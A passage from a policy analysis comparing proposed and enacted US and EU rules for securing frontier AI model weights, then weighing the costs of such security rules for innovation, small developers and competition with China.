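The most developed federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It sorts developers into three classes, and each class also has the duties of the one below:

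| Class | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register |
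| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether its protections are adequate |

The bill settles some of the problems that SAFE-AI leaves open. Its compute total explicitly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, although the definition doesn't say whether to count the compute a model uses to generate its attempts during reinforcement learning. The bill classifies companies rather than individual models, so a company with one large model and thirty small ones would know which class it was in.

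Because the higher classes require both high revenue and high spending, a laboratory that had spent $10 billion but earned $40 million would be in the lowest class, with no duty to write a security plan. The government could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better algorithms made dangerous models cheaper to train.

The bill's security clause closely resembles California's. A large developer's framework must cover cybersecurity to protect nonpublic weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. Importantly, the bill would also let a regulator write rules. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, covering every topic on the bill's list, and would have to review them at least once a year. This official could perhaps require every large developer to plan for the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop, which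 would bring the bill close to SAFE-AI.

The bill's wording may not let the regulator set requirements for a data centre, because a developer could argue in court that a power to set requirements for a document does not extend that far. The enforcement provisions also have a gap. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that frameworks must conform to the regulator's minimum requirements, but that condition is not expressly included in the section of the bill that creates the duty to have a framework and the fines for breaching it. Adding one sentence that requires developers to achieve the level of protection set by the regulations could fix both problems.

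#### A cost-benefit test for security

For very large developers, the bill would also require an assessor to judge whether the plan is good enough, which would address the main weakness of a compliance audit. The assessor would have to be independent of the AI industry, hold a government licence and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress an unwelcome finding.

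The assessor must apply a test that is poorly suited to security. A developer passes if its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The definition of catastrophic risk can cover badly guarded weights because it includes risk from the "storage" of a model.

Suppose a model brings $30 billion a year in benefits, and there is a 2 per cent yearly chance of a theft that would cost the public $50 billion. The average yearly harm is $1 billion, so the model passes easily. The $100 million control in the earlier example would save the public $500 million a year on average, yet the developer could pass without it. This test requires less protection for more useful models, although thieves may want the most useful models most. A better test would be whether the developer had adopted every control worth its cost.

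#### Audits, reports and fines

Large developers below the top class would face only the yearly compliance audit. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. But the developer would choose the auditor, and the report would cover whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own framework.

The bill is inconsistent about whether the government would see the full audit report. One paragraph requires the developer to send the Under Secretary a redacted copy, while the general rule on redactions requires an unredacted copy of anything the developer publishes in redacted form. This matters for security because the redacted passages would probably describe the weaknesses.

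The bill is stricter on theft than California's law. It treats any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical incident, even if nobody is hurt. The 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the developer cannot delay by waiting for certainty.

The fine is up to $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost up to $365 million. The firm that saved $80 million a year would lose money on average if its chance of paying that maximum exceeded about 22 per cent ($80 million ÷ $365 million). A judge could impose less, and without an enforceable minimum standard the firm might not be in violation at all.

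The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The developer could request a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

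The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this covers a present risk of harm that could be years away. A Secretary could therefore try to use the emergency power against a developer whose weights were easy to steal. Judges might read "imminent" more narrowly, so a separate power to order urgent security repairs would be safer.

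### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, an Anthropic spokesperson told the news agency AFP that the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, submit them to independent evaluation and "maintain a robust security program".

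A requirement to have a robust security programme sounds closer to a duty to protect than California's requirement to publish a plan, but its effect would depend on who defines "robust". In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who described the draft's rulemaking powers as almost nonexistent and the FRONTIER Act's as very strong. Without a regulator to define the term, a developer would first apply its own definition, and a court might review that definition only after something had gone wrong.

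Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers periodically. As in the FRONTIER Act, developers could pay them directly as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act by employing auditors continuously and giving them better access to information. Continuing access would be particularly useful for security because Elm could not improve its practices only for an auditor's visit.

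The two bills differ most sharply on emergencies. Under Anthropic's draft, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. It would have to show that cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. No other federal agency could halt a model independently.

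Bullock saw a legitimate reason for this. Of the powers in the bill, those to write rules and suspend models would be the easiest for a president to abuse against an AI company they disliked. The administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, so the company has some experience of the problem, but it also has an obvious interest in making suspension difficult.

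Disconnecting an insecure server does more to stop the theft of weights than suspending a public model, so the dispute over suspension matters less for protecting weights than it may appear. A legislature could require a judge's approval for a suspension while letting inspectors order a disconnection immediately.

The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, removing much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, objected that Anthropic was trying to use the last weeks of a Republican Congress to displace important state laws in return for transparency with little enforcement. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but thought a bill proposed in October should have gone further than one from July. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic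 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Congress had not passed any of these bills by the end of the month. Any bill still pending when the old Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

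Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The reported changes do not include a security standard for model weights.

The revision also changes the bill's effect on the states. The July text would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The revised bill would let more protective state laws stand, according to a summary that Trahan released on 19 November. The full text was not yet available when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported this ten days later. Three other House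 members, two Democrats and a Republican, published the outline of another AI safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) on the same day.

This choice could decide where the first American security standard comes from. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November California published recommendations for new AI legislation that included safety and security standards. If the legislature acted on them, the state could require developers to protect their models, not just to have a plan for it. Even the July version of the FRONTIER Act might have allowed this, because a rule on how to guard weights is arguably not a rule on transparency, audits or incident reports, though developers would certainly have disputed that in court.

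A federal law will still need Republican support. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring finds bipartisan interest in several areas but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each house. With every member voting, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

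### The withdrawn export rule

The federal government had already tried to attach security conditions to model weights without a new act of Congress. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published an export rule called the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. Openly published weights were exempt. The rule also made some authorisations for data centres abroad conditional on security requirements, including the strictest set of controls in the government's cloud security programme.

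An export rule applies when weights or chips cross a border, so it could not have substituted for SAFE-AI. A developer that kept its weights on a badly protected server in Virginia would not have needed a licence, although a foreign spy could have reached the server from abroad. The rule was also much easier for a new administration to discard than a statute would be, although a statute would take longer to pass. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

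### Comparison with SAFE-AI

Among the laws in force, only the EU's imposes a general duty to achieve adequate protection, and the details depend on a voluntary code that does not name state attackers. The US state laws require developers to follow their own published plans. The FRONTIER Act could produce a minimum standard, but only if the regulator wrote one and the courts upheld it.

| Regime | Status at the end of November 2026 | Does it compel a stated level of protection? | Outside check |
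|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | Hypothetical | Yes: baseline controls for everyone, and defence against nation-states in Tier 1 | Audits in Tiers 1 and 2; government penetration tests in Tier 1 |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, but only "adequate" protection; the code adds insiders and non-state attackers as a minimum | Commission can demand documents and access to models |
| California SB 53 | In force | No: a published plan that the developer must follow | No compulsory audit |
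| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | No: a published plan | State oversight office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | No: a safety framework | Yearly independent compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Not enacted; under revision | Not in the bill itself: a published plan, with minimum requirements left to regulations | Yearly compliance audit; licensed assessor for the largest developers |
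| Anthropic's draft | Not enacted; company promised revisions | Only in general terms: a "robust security program" | Registered evaluators |
| January 2025 export rule | Withdrawn | Yes, but only as a condition of certain export authorisations | Commerce Department, through licensing |

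## Weighing the costs to innovation and small firms

Most of the laws and bills compared so far require less of small developers than of large ones, because security takes money and time that a small company may not have. Security standards require equipment, staff and paperwork. They can also slow research by limiting who can access the weights, delay releases, and keep some companies from starting. A regulator could estimate some of these burdens in advance, but hardly anyone has tried.

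### Equipment and staff

There seems to be no published estimate of what a frontier developer would need to spend to reach SL3, SL4 or SL5, and no reliable public figure for the cost of meeting the security duties in the EU's code or the American state laws.

RAND's staffing rule for SL3 requires at least 24 security specialists, or 5 per cent of staff if that is more, which allows a rough estimate of one part of the cost. Assuming each specialist costs $500,000 a year, the smallest team would cost $12 million a year. Above 480 employees, the 5 per cent rule applies, so a company of 4,000 would need 200 specialists at $100 million a year, although it might already employ many of them. A company of 40 would need the same 24 specialists as a company of 480, and hiring them would increase its staff by 60 per cent.

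Fixed costs like these favour large companies. If a security programme costs $20 million a year whatever the size of the company, it takes up 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion and 20 per cent at one that earns $100 million. If sales held steady, the large company could cover the cost by raising its prices by 0.1 per cent, while the small one would have to raise them by 20 per cent or ask its investors for more money.

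At the frontier, though, security is a small part of a developer's costs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Chips alone make up roughly half to two-thirds of development cost. In the earlier example, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost $140 million. If frontier costs kept growing 3.5 times a year, a competitor's run one year later would cost $490 million, and the $20 million security programme would fall from 14 per cent of the cost of the run to 4 per cent. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. The price of chips and researchers is a far bigger barrier to entry than a security rule would be.

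For companies behind the frontier, by contrast, securing a model could cost more than developing it. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, matching a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than $10 million in 2026. If the law required the full security programme, a start-up that spent $5 million on such a model would have to spend $20 million a year protecting it.

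### Slower research and later releases

According to *Security*, a talk by a speaker from the SL5 Task Force, some researchers still keep model weights on their own laptops. The speaker expects developers to start keeping weights only in data centres, which would remove an easy target but make work less convenient. At SL4, any change to the software staff use to access the weights must wait at least 24 hours. If an engineer needs five attempts to fix a fault in that software, a job that could otherwise be done in an afternoon would take most of a week.

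If a developer has 500 researchers who each cost $1 million a year, and restricted access wastes 5 per cent of their time, the small delays add up to a loss of $25 million a year, more than the $20 million programme. The 5 per cent is only an assumption, and a real figure would require comparing research teams before and after a developer tightened its controls. Developers could make that comparison themselves, and a regulator could ask them to.

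At SL5, a developer might have to carry storage drives between sites to train one model across them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives the speculative example of reinforcement learning in which the sites synchronise once a day. Sites that train together normally exchange updates far more often. A developer that had built data centres in several places because no single site had enough electricity would lose much of their value for training.

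Developers already weigh security against research speed. Google DeepMind's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends only SL2 for models that are good at manipulating people. Its reasons are that such harm develops more slowly and that society can defend itself in other ways, which "count against security mitigations with substantial costs to innovation". This is a reasonable way to choose a security level, but the company choosing it bears all the losses from slower research and only part of the harm if a model is stolen.

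A late release can cost more than all the equipment. Suppose Elm, the developer that earns $20 billion a year, expects a new model to bring in another $2 billion a year. Each day of delay would cost it about $5.5 million in sales. A four-day delay would therefore cost more than a year of the $20 million programme, and a 30-day wait for approval of its security plan would cost about $164 million.

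Elm's loss would be larger than society's, because many customers would buy from a competitor. Those customers would lose only the difference between Elm's new model and the next best one. The delay would do more harm if the new model could do something valuable that no other model can, such as finding a drug or repairing a serious software flaw.

### Paperwork and audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) gives some of the few public estimates of the cost of auditing frontier AI developers. A basic audit, lasting from several weeks to a few months, might cost $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million or more, and one with continuous access several million dollars a year. These audits would cover safety as well as security. Brundage and colleagues call the uncertainty in their estimates "very high".

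Even the cheapest kind of audit would be expensive in SAFE-AI's middle tier, where every developer needs one each year. A start-up with $3 million in revenue would spend 10 to 20 per cent of it, or $300,000 to $600,000, on each audit. If 100 American developers fell into the tier, as in the earlier example, they would spend $30 million to $60 million a year in total, much of it on checking models that few states would want to steal.

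Reports also take up the time of people who could be improving security. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to a draft requirement that developers report every six months on whether they were following their safety frameworks. It argued that this would divert safety engineers into writing redundant documents. This is plausible, but the submission doesn't estimate the time lost. If reporting occupied two security specialists full-time, it would use 8 per cent of the smallest SL3 team's time and 1 per cent of a 200-person team's.

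### Small defence contractors

The closest official cost figures come from the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that replaced contractors' own assurances with a system of checks. Level 1 covers basic contract information. Level 2 covers sensitive unclassified information and has 110 requirements. Level 3 adds 24 more to resist skilled and persistent attackers, including those who work for states. The department forecast these costs for one contractor:

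| Cost | Small contractor | Larger contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment, each year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2 outside certification, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Extra Level 3 controls, one-off | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Extra Level 3 controls, each year | $490,000 | $4.12 million |

In these forecasts, proving compliance costs almost the same whatever the size of the company. A small contractor pays 89 per cent of what a larger one pays for Level 2 certification, and more than the larger one for the Level 1 self-assessment. The department assumed that small companies would hire outside help at about $260 an hour, while larger ones would use their own specialists at less than half that rate. But the Level 3 controls cost a small contractor only about an eighth of what they cost a larger one, because the small one has fewer computers and simpler systems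 to protect.

This suggests that in AI regulation, audits and reports are the requirements most likely to overwhelm a small company and the easiest to trim. The official figures also give a rough price for extra defence against states. Averaged over ten years, ignoring interest, Level 3 would cost a larger contractor about $6.2 million a year and a small one about $760,000.

A frontier developer would probably pay far more. The Level 3 figures cover only the 24 requirements added to the 110 that a contractor should already meet. Contractors mostly guard documents, which staff can lock away when nobody needs them, while a developer has to protect weights that thousands of chips and many researchers use every day.

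The Department of Defense's forecasts for Levels 1 and 2 also leave out the cost of the security controls, because earlier rules had required contractors to install them by 2017. The 2019 audit showed that some had not done so, and they would have to pay for the missing controls as well as the certificate. AI developers have no comparable earlier duty, so a complete forecast for SAFE-AI would have to include the full cost of both the controls and certification.

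These are predictions, and there is much less evidence of what happened to small firms. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, states that small businesses make up about three-quarters of the defence industry's companies and that some may stop working with the department because of the cost. It does not give the number that have left. ExecutiveGov reported that one small contractor, IntelliGenesis, was frustrated by high costs, excessive paperwork and long waits for assessors, but a single complaint does not show how common these problems are.

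Start-ups that never bid are even harder to count. Mitch and colleagues cite reports that many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, find the defence rules a significant barrier because they rarely have their own security team. GAO reports that the department expects the whole scheme to cost about $4.0 billion a year. That averages $20,000 for each of roughly 200,000 companies, but costs differ widely between a company that fills in a yearly form and one that has to build a Level 3 network.

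A defence contractor that finds the rules too expensive can turn to civilian customers. A developer covered by SAFE-AI could avoid its rules only by training smaller models or moving abroad. The effect on any one company could therefore be harsher than in defence, although SAFE-AI's strictest tier would reach far fewer companies.

### Evidence from European data-protection law

Economists have measured the effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) much more closely. The law took effect in May 2018 and governs how organisations collect and use personal data.

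*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared young technology companies in the EU with those in the United States before and after the regulation took effect. Afterwards, the European companies had fewer funding rounds and raised less money relative to the American ones. The comparison is sensible, but it can't distinguish investment that disappeared from investment that moved to the United States, which would widen the gap without reducing total investment.

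*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, found the largest effect. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave. In the quarters after the law took effect, the number of new apps fell by half. The law affected so many apps at once that there were few unaffected ones for comparison, so other changes in the app business at the same time may explain part of the fall.

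In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 leading websites used. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Across all suppliers, the effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted longer in advertising, where regulators paid most attention.

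Very little of this applies to SAFE-AI's top tier. The GDPR covers almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, and much of its cost came from losing data that companies had used to earn money. A rule on guarding model weights would not take away anything a developer sells. It would also apply to companies that can afford enormous training runs, not to hobbyists who make free apps.

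The studies are a better guide to the lower tiers. SAFE-AI's lowest tier has no lower limit, so, like the GDPR, it would reach thousands of people with little money at stake, some of whom would probably give up. The study of websites also points to a danger in the middle tier. If business customers fear trouble from a supplier with poor security, they may choose the largest AI developer as the safe option, even when a small one complies just as well. A public register of companies that had passed an audit would reduce the largest developer's advantage.

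### The China objection

Mitch and colleagues report a concern that strict requirements could slow even rich American developers and help competitors in China, who may not face similar rules. They do not estimate the size of the slowdown. The usual reply is that weak security also helps Chinese developers, because stealing a model saves them months of work.

Both arguments can be right, and a simple calculation shows what decides between them. Let *L* be the American lead in months, *s* the months of progress that a rule costs each year, and *d* the amount by which it cuts the yearly chance that a rival steals the leading model. If a theft wipes out the whole lead, the rule protects more of the lead than it costs when

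*d* × *L* > *s*.

Suppose the lead is eight months. A strict rule that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 30 per cent to 10 per cent saves an average of 1.6 months of that lead a year, so it would be worth a one-month slowdown. The control in the earlier example cut the chance only from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It would save about two and a half days a year, so even a one-week slowdown would lose more of the lead than the control protected.

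The reply to the China objection holds only if the rule can stop the theft in question. SL2 and SL3 would impose much of the burden but provide little protection against a state intelligence service. The reply therefore works best for SL4 and SL5, which slow research the most. A legislature worried about China has little reason to stop at a moderate standard for its leading models.

The calculation probably overstates the damage from a theft in one respect. A thief gets a finished model but not the researchers who made it, and still needs chips to run it. The American developer also keeps working on the next model. But a stolen model that can do AI research might help the thief close the rest of the gap, and the calculation leaves out any attack the thief carries out with the model.

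Guarding weights also cannot stop competitors from catching up by other means. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) models what happens after someone first demonstrates a new capability. Hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so reproducing the capability becomes cheaper and more organisations find it worthwhile. Keeping the weights secret delays competitors, but the faster these costs fall, the shorter the delay. In the calculation, *L* should count only the head start that would have lasted without a theft.

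Mitch and colleagues point out that fear of foreign competition could discourage developers from joining an industry security scheme, which opponents of compulsion sometimes offer as the answer to that competition. A company that expects to lose ground to China has a reason to avoid expensive security whether the government or an industry body asks for it. Government money to pay for the controls would address the concern about competition more directly than a weaker rule, although it wouldn't make up for the time researchers lose.

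### Publishing the weights

A duty to keep model weights secret conflicts with the practice of publishing them. RAND's 2024 report set this problem aside, as did the speaker in *Security*, who called open weights "a whole other situation".

SAFE-AI does not mention publishing model weights either. Its sample rule would require developers to prevent "unauthorized access" to weights by state attackers. A developer that publishes its weights authorises everyone to have them, so it could argue it had nothing left to protect. But it might still have to meet the baseline controls for storing the weights, even though anyone could download them. A statute would have to exempt published models, set conditions on publication or forbid it.

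The argument for exempting open models is that they spread the benefits of AI. Start-ups and universities that cannot afford to train a frontier model can study and adapt open ones, which makes the market less dependent on a few large companies. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish their models too, so American restrictions would not eliminate open models.

But a full exemption would reward a developer for publishing the weights that the law is meant to protect from theft. Suppose a start-up earns $10 million a year by selling access to a powerful model and would have to spend $20 million a year to protect it. It would be better off giving the model away. The intelligence service that the law was meant to keep out could then download the weights.

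If a legislature exempts published models, the exemption should begin only on the day of release. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability before then can still cancel the release, but cancelling won't keep the model from someone who has already stolen the weights. After release, the developer should continue to protect the official copy from tampering and publish its cryptographic fingerprint so that users can check their downloads for alterations.

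A conditional rule would let a developer publish a powerful model only after tests showed that it added little to the dangers from models already available. The testers should first remove the model's safeguards, since anyone who downloads it can do the same. This option keeps most of the benefits of openness, because most models would pass. However, nobody can recall a published model if the test was wrong or someone later finds a better way to use it. Testing would also delay releases, and a small developer might not be able to pay for it.

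Banning publication of the weights of models above some threshold would make the rules more consistent, since it makes little sense to fine one company because spies copied its model while letting another publish an equally capable one. A ban is also simple to enforce, because publication happens in the open. However, it would strengthen the companies that sell access to closed models, and it would protect a capability only until a foreign developer published something similar. A developer could also challenge the ban as a restriction on speech, and American courts have not settled whether publishing weights counts as speech.

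The conditional rule is the best of the three for models that might be dangerous, provided the government pays for small developers' tests. An exemption makes more sense for models below a modest compute threshold, because testing them would find too few dangerous ones to justify the cost. A ban is reasonable only for a model that has failed the test, and it should end when equally dangerous models are available anyway.

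### Ways to reduce the burden

An exemption helps a small company most, because it removes the paperwork as well as the controls. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a late amendment to California's SB 1047 that limited the bill to models costing at least $100 million to train. Such an exemption leaves a dangerous model unprotected if it was cheap to build, and it covers more capable models each year as training costs fall. If costs keep falling as *Sovereign by necessity?* describes, a model just above the limit today might cost about $10 million to reproduce in three years, and its new developer would be exempt.

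Case-by-case exemptions could also weaken the standards if the regulator grants too many. The Department of Defense lets senior officials waive its certification requirement, and GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the scheme's purpose of checking that contractors comply. An AI regulator under pressure from a popular start-up would also be tempted to grant waivers.

Tiers give every covered model some protection, but too little to a model whose danger is underestimated. The defence scheme sets its levels by the sensitivity of the information, not the size of the company, so a small contractor with critical information must meet Level 3. It can save money by keeping that information on a small, separate part of its network and having assessors examine only that part. A start-up could protect its one powerful model the same way, though an attacker could still enter through the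 less secure part of the company and steal an employee's login.

Industry often asks for outcome-based rules. The submission in the German lobby register proposed them in place of detailed instructions for storing weights, and Mitch and colleagues expect them to help companies with unusual systems or little money. But they may hurt very small companies. A large developer has specialists who can design an alternative and defend it to an inspector, while a start-up would have to hire a consultant and might prefer a list of products to buy. A regulator could accept a standard list of controls as sufficient and also let any developer propose something equally good. This would make inspections slower and less consistent, and attackers who knew what most small companies used would target the controls on the standard list.

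The defence scheme also has **phased deadlines**, with requirements entering contracts over three years from November 2025. According to the consultancy BDO's article *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality*, the rollout will affect an estimated 1,104 small companies in the first year, 5,565 in the second, 18,554 in the third and 229,818 by the fourth. The last figure is larger than GAO's count of all defence contractors, which shows how rough these forecasts are. A gradual start also gives the market time to train assessors. By December 2025 the scheme's accreditation body had authorised 92 assessment firms.

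A three-year delay is too long for frontier AI. If other developers can match a leading model within a year, the delay would leave several generations of models exposed during the only period when secrecy mattered. It would be better to set deadlines by type of control rather than by company. Every top-tier developer could limit access to its model weights and count the copies within weeks, then have a year or more for changes that require new buildings or hardware.

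**Shared secure facilities** would spread the fixed cost of security. If securing an approved data centre cost $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $100 million would pay 20 per cent of its revenue to secure one alone, but only 1 per cent if it rented space alongside 19 similar companies and they split the cost equally. Inspectors could also examine the building once for all 20 companies.

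A single break-in at a shared facility could expose 20 models instead of one, so the facility would need stronger defences than any tenant would need alone, as well as strict separation between tenants. Its owner might also be a cloud company that competes with them. Research would be difficult there too. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running models, with one-way data links and carefully verified hardware, that engineers could build today with proven technology. But limited connections, fixed software and restricted entry make it unsuitable for general use, and the paper recommends it for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. A start-up could serve a finished model from such a facility more easily than it could develop one there.

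**Public help** has a strong economic justification because most of the benefit of better security goes to the public. In the earlier worked example, the government could pay the $80 million a year the company would lose by installing the control, and the public would still be far better off. Free testing and staff vetting would be more modest forms of help, and some vetting may be impossible without the government. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes something much more ambitious, a national effort to reach SL5.

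Defence contractors' use of free cybersecurity help has varied widely between programmes. GAO reports that by July 2025, 21,535 companies had joined Project Spectrum, which offers training and advice. About 1,600 were using the National Security Agency's free services in August, and a programme that pairs inexperienced companies with experienced ones had only 65 pairs. Industry representatives told GAO that the help was generally useful, but the number of participants does not show whether their security improved. Such help need not lower the standard for anyone. It reduces protection indirectly, because a team testing a small developer is unavailable to test a frontier laboratory.

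Finally, a regulator can **assess costs in advance**. The nuclear regulator does this for rules that affect its licensees, the Department of Homeland Security did it for chemical plants, and Mitch and colleagues include it among SAFE-AI's safeguards. An assessment can expose a requirement that is expensive and protects little, but only if the regulator forecasts costs honestly. Contractors complained that the Department of Defense's first cost estimates for its certification scheme were too low, and the department raised some of them.

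Assessing costs first takes time, during which the old level of protection continues. The department's inspector general reported contractors' failings in July 2019. The department issued an interim rule in 2020, paused it in 2021 and completed the new version in 2024. The rollout will finish in late 2028, more than nine years after the report. The cost assessment caused only part of that delay, and much of it came from rewriting the scheme. An AI law could avoid a similar wait by immediately requiring a few cheap controls, such as two-step login and a register of every copy of the weights, while officials assess the cost of the rest.
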